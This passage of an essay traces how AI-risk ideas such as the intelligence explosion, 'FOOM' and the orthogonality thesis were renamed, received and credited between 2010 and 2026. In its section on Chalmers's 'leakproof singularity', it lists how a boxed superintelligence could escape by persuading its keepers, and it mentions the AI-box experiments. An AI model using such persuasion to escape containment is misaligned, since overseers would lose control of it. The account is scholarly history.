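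His point about speed is weaker. He wrote that if one machine runs ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long. That is true of a mathematics problem with no deadline, but in a race between two laboratories, or between an AI and the people trying to stop it, the extra time may decide the outcome.

Davis disagreed most with Bostrom about ethics. He thought that teaching a machine ordinary human morality was one of the easier problems in AI. He proposed choosing a group of admirable dead people, letting the machine read their biographies, and telling it to do nothing that they would "have mostly seriously disapproved of". They had to be dead so that the machine couldn't manipulate their preferences. If a machine could understand morality, he saw no great technical difficulty in getting it to obey.

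But people can understand a rule without following it, as swindlers do. Bostrom had an academic name for this point, the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Davis had read the book and still disagreed, so the academic name hadn't been enough to persuade him. He did thank Muehlhauser for feedback on the review, and Muehlhauser had hoped for this sort of exchange with critics.

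Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, was much more favourable. He wrote that Bostrom's book "substantially raises the bar" for work on long-term AI risk, which had mostly appeared in conference papers, journalists' books and wide-ranging collections such as *Singularity Hypotheses*. He found the book clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than these. He also praised its ideas, principles and "terms", so the vocabulary seems to have contributed to his good opinion.

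However, Brundage also noted that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had recommended *Superintelligence*, and that Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research. Many people must have opened the book because famous people recommended it, whatever terms Bostrom used.

Besides Hanson's objection to a single runaway project, Brundage reported two other researchers' doubts about a rapid intelligence explosion. Katja Grace, who ran the LessWrong reading group on the book, had found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology strongly affects how fast it improves. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine learning researcher, suspected that AI might hit a "wall" of growing complexity, which could also explain why whales and elephants aren't superintelligent despite their larger brains. Brundage thought that settling these disagreements would require a rigorous account of intelligence and that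 AI researchers hadn't agreed on one.

He took Hanson's objection from a blog post with "FOOM" in its title, and Grace's from a post on LessWrong. His reference list includes both posts, although two anonymous reviewers had commented on earlier versions of his article. In this case, the arguments entered academic discussion even though they came from blogs and one post had "FOOM" in its title.

### What machine learning researchers liked in 2022

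Later evidence about style comes from a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022). Gates and Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety, including articles and talks, to about 28 researchers randomly selected from authors at three major machine learning conferences. Everyone received the introductions in the same order, with the authors' names attached, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

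The researchers gave the highest overall ratings to "More is Different for AI", a series of blog posts by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Gates' own talk, about what AI researchers think of these risks, came second. Joe Carlsmith's talk "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" came last, just behind an essay by Ajeya Cotra on why alignment could be hard. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who worked on AI. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

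This complicates Muehlhauser's 2011 advice to use the language of philosophers, because these readers disliked philosophy. Yudkowsky had replied that philosophers weren't the audience he needed, and the study gives that reply some support. The text these academics liked most was a set of blog posts, so they could enjoy writing that hadn't appeared in a journal.

*What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling* can't show that style produced the ratings. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. They may have been popular because they made fewer claims that anyone would dispute. Gates agreed that the materials differed in content as well as presentation. A commenter on the Alignment Forum added that an article with nothing about AI risk could have won, because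 the questions measured whether people liked a text, not whether it made them take the danger seriously.

The survey had other problems. The materials took about three and a half hours, so people who agreed to take part may have been unusually interested. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey when they rated Gates' talk. The top two had close average "liking" scores, 5.7 and 5.4, and one reader calculated that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 29% of the time.

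Another commenter thought the real cause might be status, since the same sentence can seem deep when a respected colleague writes it and "speculative" when a stranger does. They suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates found the idea plausible but doubted that the team would have the money, time and access to researchers needed to do it.

### How to test the words alone

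To test the effect of vocabulary, an experimenter would have to change only the terms and keep the author's name the same. Swapping the author's name would test the effect of reputation instead.

An experiment could test whether academic wording wins more attention. The experimenter would randomly give each reader one of two versions of a two-page argument. One version uses "FOOM", "seed AI" and "unFriendly AI", and the other uses "intelligence explosion", "recursive self-improvement" and "misaligned AI". The versions are otherwise identical, including how they define their terms. Readers would then say whether they would finish the paper, recommend it to a colleague or send it out for peer review. Half of each group could see a famous philosopher's name on the paper and the other half an unknown blogger's, which would show whether wording matters more when the author has no reputation to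 rely on.

The readers should also restate the claim in their own words. If one group thinks it is judging a takeover within a week and the other imagines decades of progress, they are rating different claims, so the difference between their ratings doesn't measure the effect of a more respectable word.

The 2022 study had too few readers to detect a small effect. Its ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, judging by the figures for the top two texts. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points would require about 200 readers for each version, while a difference of a full point would require about 20.

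None of the cases from 2010 to 2014 resembles this experiment. Bostrom's book had new terms, but it also had an Oxford professor as its author, a university press, hundreds of pages of argument and famous endorsements, any of which could win readers by itself. The effect of wording is especially hard to separate from that of peer review and editing, because they can also improve the argument, as Muehlhauser found with his own two chapters. If academics preferred the published chapters to his blog posts, it may have been because the reasoning was better.

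### "Intelligence explosion" in 2025 and 2026

Established researchers now use Good's phrase in their titles. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its main calculation starts from existing trends. Each year, AI systems become ten times as efficient and the available computing power grows 2.5-fold, so companies can run about 25 times as many systems at a given level of ability. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. If AI systems and people start out doing equal amounts of research, the total grows about 13-fold in a year.

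In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues gave the term much more prominent support in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their 20 co-authors include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into "months or less".

Unlike Good and Yudkowsky, Chan and colleagues had data on how AI research responds to effort. They use a number, *r*, that plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At the average of these estimates, each doubling in the quality of AI software takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about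 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at the present rate would take about five weeks.

The uncertainty is large. For two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, and the calculation does not account for possible shortages of computing power and data.

Even these authors write in a note that specifying precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion is "tricky" and needs more work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* criticises many of the field's economic models for measuring how efficiently AI systems run, which determines how many a company can afford, and leaving out whether the systems become more intelligent. It calls what these models describe a "labour explosion". Economists have partly avoided Davis's 2014 objection by measuring something other than intelligence, though they still use the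 term "intelligence explosion".

Hinton and Bengio now write about an "intelligence explosion" rather than FOOM, but the phrase can't by itself explain why academics became interested when they did. Academics largely ignored it for decades after Good published it in 1965.

Bengio's interest is much more likely to have come from changes in AI than from a change in vocabulary. The same term was available in 2015, when he expressed doubts about superintelligence, and in 2026, when he signed the paper. Between those years, AI systems began to write most of the code at the companies that build them. He may not have changed his mind completely, since his earlier remark was a guess about a possible limit and the new paper lists diminishing returns among the obstacles.

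Hinton described the change similarly in a post of 3 October 2026, saying the idea is old but many leading researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Dong Jing quotes the post in *"AI Godfather" Hinton's First RSI Paper*, a Chinese news report.

Chalmers, Muehlhauser and others revived Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" around 2010, which may still have made it easier for later researchers to discuss the idea without embarrassment. Showing this would require evidence that those researchers learned the phrase from these writers, or would have ignored the same data under the heading "FOOM".

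## Who was credited after the words changed

It is hard to show where Hinton or Bengio picked up the phrase "intelligence explosion", because people rarely record where they learned a phrase. But the notes and reference lists of the first academic papers give some idea of who was still credited for an argument after its vocabulary changed.

### Two reference lists

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote as an outsider introducing the subject to philosophers. Yudkowsky had been working on the subject for more than a decade when he wrote his 2013 report. The table compares whom they cited, based on their notes and reference lists, not on a published study.

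| Earlier source | Chalmers, 2010 | Yudkowsky, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Good's 1965 paper | Cited for the basic argument | Cited for the thesis and its name |
| Yudkowsky's 2007 chapter on seed AI | Not listed | Not listed |
| Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI risk | Cited for "provably friendly AI" | Cited for the problem of Friendly AI |
| The blog debate of late 2008 | Not listed | Two posts by Hanson and two by Yudkowsky |
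| The SL4 mailing list | Not listed; a general mention of "Internet forums" | Not listed |

Both men quote Good's paragraph on their first page, and Yudkowsky adds a note about Good's life, including his birth name. Neither cites the chapter on seed AI. Yudkowsky wrote that chapter himself, so a missing reference doesn't have to mean that one writer was taking credit from another. He does cite another chapter of the same book to explain what artificial general intelligence is.

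Chalmers cited a post that Hanson published on Overcoming Bias in October 2009 and another blogger's attack on the idea of general intelligence, so a refusal to cite blogs can't explain why he left out the 2008 debate. He also cited an article Hanson wrote in 1994 for *Extropy*, a transhumanist magazine. Chalmers may not have read the debate, or he may not have needed it, since his argument didn't depend on a sudden takeoff.

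Muehlhauser and Salamon also cited both Good and Yudkowsky in 2012, and Bostrom credited Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" in *Superintelligence*. The mailing lists received less credit, though academics could cite them. Yampolskiy's 2015 paper cites two SL4 messages.

### A new name with the old credit

Chalmers renamed a proposal the "leakproof singularity" and credited the person who had the idea. Under this proposal, people would build the first advanced AIs inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape, and watch how they behaved before deciding whether to let them affect the real world.

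He then explained why this can't fully work:

1. An AI that nobody can observe is useless, and as soon as people observe it, information gets out.
2. If it can also talk to people, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure if they gave it access to the world.
3. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out exactly what to say.
4. People would therefore have to stop information about themselves from getting in. But they designed the simulated world, and the AI might learn something about them from its design.

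Chalmers thought the precautions were still worthwhile for the early, weaker systems.

Yudkowsky and his readers used the term "boxing" an AI for what Chalmers called the leakproof singularity. Chalmers refers in a note to Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments of 2002, in which one person plays the AI and tries to persuade another to let it out. A philosopher who knew only Chalmers's term could use that note to find the older one and learn who ran the experiments.

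### Credit that moved to a later work

Muehlhauser and Helm cite nine works, in order of date, for their opening warning about an AI whose goals differ from ours. The first is a 2000 article by Bill Joy, and the first by Yudkowsky is his 2008 chapter in the Oxford volume. Yudkowsky had published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, before Bostrom's 2003 paper and the judge Richard Posner's 2004 book, but a reader going by the cited dates would think that Joy, Bostrom and Posner had all written about the danger before him.

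The 2008 chapter was the obvious one to cite because it was shorter, more recent and published by a university press. Citing it still credits Yudkowsky with the argument, but dates the argument seven years too late.

Similarly, Muehlhauser and Helm cite three of Good's papers for the idea of an intelligence explosion but none for its danger, although Good had already written in the 1959 paper that the result might be extermination.

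An author sometimes loses little when a more respectable work is cited in place of the original. Yudkowsky cites an unpublished paper that Matt Mahoney wrote in 2010 about self-improving programs, not the 2008 SL4 messages in which Mahoney first raised the subject, but Mahoney still gets the credit. Peter de Blanc, who answered Mahoney on the list with a good counterexample, isn't in the references at all. Credit can move to a more respectable work only if the author writes one, and people who make good points in emails often don't.

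Yudkowsky also cites the wrong site for his two posts from the debate. He lists them as LessWrong posts of November 2008, but LessWrong didn't open until February 2009. The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias and were later copied to LessWrong. Because he lists Hanson's posts under Overcoming Bias, a reader would think the two men had argued on separate blogs.

### Credit that disappeared

Chalmers has a section on how to give an AI good values, and he says in a note that *Creating Friendly AI* discusses most of the same issues "in much more depth". But he names the Singularity Institute as the author, so readers of the note wouldn't learn that Yudkowsky wrote it. He also leaves the document out of his bibliography, so a citation count based on the bibliography would miss it. This was probably an oversight, because Chalmers cites four other works under Yudkowsky's name.

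Yudkowsky received less credit for the idea of "seed AI." Chalmers points out that a system much less intelligent than a person might also start an intelligence explosion, as long as it could improve itself. This is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI, and *Creating Friendly AI* has a section on the idea. Chalmers uses neither the term nor Yudkowsky's name here, and his example is Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

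Chalmers could easily have thought of this idea himself, since it follows from his own argument, and the Gödel machine is a more exact example of it. But a reader who followed the reference would find a machine that works alone by proving theorems, not Yudkowsky's account of a weak AI and its programmers working together to improve the AI.

Chalmers wrote that others had discussed his main themes "many times before", especially outside universities. He said an invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit had spurred him to think about them further, and he thanked Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute for comments. These remarks are an honest account of how he came to the subject, but a reader can't tell from them which idea came from whom.

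### Were the ideas too familiar to cite?

The sociologist Robert Merton called one innocent way of losing credit "obliteration by incorporation". An idea becomes so familiar in a field that people stop citing its source, and eventually many don't know where the idea came from. Biologists who mention the double helix, for example, don't usually cite Watson and Crick's 1953 paper. In a way this is a compliment, because it happens only to ideas that nearly everybody in the field has accepted.

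Good's name, by contrast, became more prominent as the idea spread, although academics largely ignored his article at first. Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010), a notice for a talk by Chalmers, introduces the singularity as "I.J. Good's 'intelligence explosion'". The phrase helped keep his name attached to the idea, because anyone explaining where the phrase came from had to mention him.

Merton's explanation doesn't fit Yudkowsky's missing credit in academic papers either. Shanahan (2012), a reply to Chalmers in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, mentions an AI that engineered or "morphed into" a more sophisticated successor. The note cites Good, Moravec, Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers, but not Yudkowsky. Few readers of that journal would have known Yudkowsky's work, so it can't have been too familiar to need a reference. Informality alone doesn't explain the omission, because the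 note includes Vinge's essay and Kurzweil's popular book. The same note credits Chalmers with the term "AI+", which was only two years old but easy to credit because a single well-known paper had introduced it.

The explanation fits "FOOM" better. Yudkowsky used the phrase "AI-go-FOOM" in his 2013 report, but his reference list has no entry for Hanson's post "AI Go Foom". People who had followed the debate hardly needed a reference, but he was also trying to reach economists who hadn't, and they would have taken the phrase for anonymous slang. Writers can omit a source simply because they know the idea well, even when their readers don't and can't supply the source themselves.

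### Searching under the new name

Yudkowsky's 2013 reference list is a convenient, small test of whether an economist who hears about the "intelligence explosion" can find out what critics have said about it. He and Hanson had been arguing about the subject for years, and he cites both sides.

Only one title in Yudkowsky's reference list contains "intelligence explosion", that of the chapter by Muehlhauser and Salamon, who take the idea seriously. Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter has the phrase in its later title, but Yudkowsky lists it under the earlier one. Neither chapter is by critics of the idea.

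A search of the titles for the old word "singularity" finds nine, including Hanson's "Outside View of the Singularity" and Selmer Bringsjord's "Belief in the Singularity is Logically Brittle". It misses Hanson's "Shared AI Wins", which is part of his case against a single runaway project. A search for "FOOM" finds no titles.

Somebody who knows only the new name and searches only titles will find the case for the idea before the case against it, because the people who renamed it were mostly its supporters, and they could retitle their own work but not their critics'. Searching the full texts would work better, as would reading Yudkowsky's report, which discusses the objections.

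Hanson had a related complaint in 2014. Of the few dozen online reviews of *Superintelligence* he had read, only two, both on Goodreads, mentioned his main objection. The new vocabulary may have had little to do with this, since Hanson also thought Bostrom's book hardly discussed the objection, and reviewers usually write about what is in the book. But his own review had "Foom" in its title, so a reader looking for criticism of a "fast takeoff" could miss it too.

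Editors can fairly easily help readers find criticism of the idea, even if those readers have never heard the word "foom". The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good and often work on AI risk. An editor of its *Intelligence explosion* page added Magnus Vinding's "A Contra AI FOOM Reading List" to the further reading, and somebody filed a post called "Why I'm Sceptical of Foom" under the same heading. Springer did something even simpler in 2012, when it printed Hanson's objections to Muehlhauser and Salamon directly after their chapter.

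### Older sources that came back

Replacing a blog word could also lead readers to an older source. "FOOM" leads to a 2008 debate, while "intelligence explosion" leads to 1965, or to 1959 for a reader who follows Muehlhauser and Helm's references. Chalmers also mentioned a 1932 short story, John Campbell's "The Last Evolution", as perhaps the best-known science-fiction forerunner.

He did the same for a related argument about speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky imagined AIs that double the speed of computers every two years, as human engineers did. Once the AIs run on these faster computers, two years of work takes them one year, then six months, then three. The total time is

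2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

so after four years there would have been infinitely many doublings, if physics allowed it. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's "succinct version", but first credits the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who had published the argument in 1985.

The claim that Bostrom called the "orthogonality thesis" resembles a much older view of David Hume's. Chalmers doesn't use Bostrom's term, and describes the issue as a dispute between Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume thought a being could value anything at all, however rational it was, while Kant thought a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence brings rationality, then an intelligence explosion might also produce a "morality explosion". Chalmers sided more with Hume but wasn't certain.

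In this case, the new technical term, "orthogonality thesis", obscured the history of the debate. Anyone who starts from Hume and Kant finds more than two centuries of argument on both sides. Yudkowsky's 2013 reference list includes recent papers on the thesis by Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, but nothing by Hume or Kant.

### Warnings from inside the community

Effective altruists have warned each other not to suggest that older ideas, such as comparative advantage and moral uncertainty, came from their movement. In one story, an experienced member explained a very common idea from economics to a newcomer and called it a "concept from EA". The newcomer, who had studied economics, found this strange and off-putting. In another, somebody implied that "carving reality at its joints" was a LessWrong phrase, although people commonly trace it to Plato.

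The advice was practical as well as polite. People who think their own group invented an idea won't look for other people's work on it. Muehlhauser had made a similar point to LessWrong readers in 2011, when he told them that one movement within mainstream philosophy had held their standard views for half a century.

### Critics of the community's origins

Outside critics have made larger claims about where the ideas came from. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors described AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with its own ways of producing and spreading knowledge. They traced its founding ideas to effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, and described how its forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions reinforce one another. Their argument is mainly about how the community works, and it doesn't depend on anyone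 having renamed an idea to disguise it.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a stronger claim in the same journal that year, arguing that the aim of building artificial general intelligence has its roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They connected the two through a group of ideologies they call "TESCREAL", which includes transhumanism, Extropianism and effective altruism. They also said that the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people building these systems evade accountability.

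James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh had already replied to an earlier version of the TESCREAL argument in 2023. They compared it to a conspiracy theory and said it ignored the left-wing and egalitarian traditions within the same movements.

The citation history supports part of the critics' complaint. If a paper opens with Good, Turing and von Neumann, its readers may never learn that people on transhumanist mailing lists spent years developing the arguments. Some readers would want to know that when judging the writers' motives. But the arguments' origin doesn't show that they are wrong, since whether an AI gets good returns from improving itself doesn't depend on who first discussed it. Reference lists also can't settle the claim about eugenics, which needs evidence of what people believed and whom they learned it from.

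Chalmers used the academic words but openly acknowledged the discussion outside universities, so not everyone who used them was hiding where the ideas came from.
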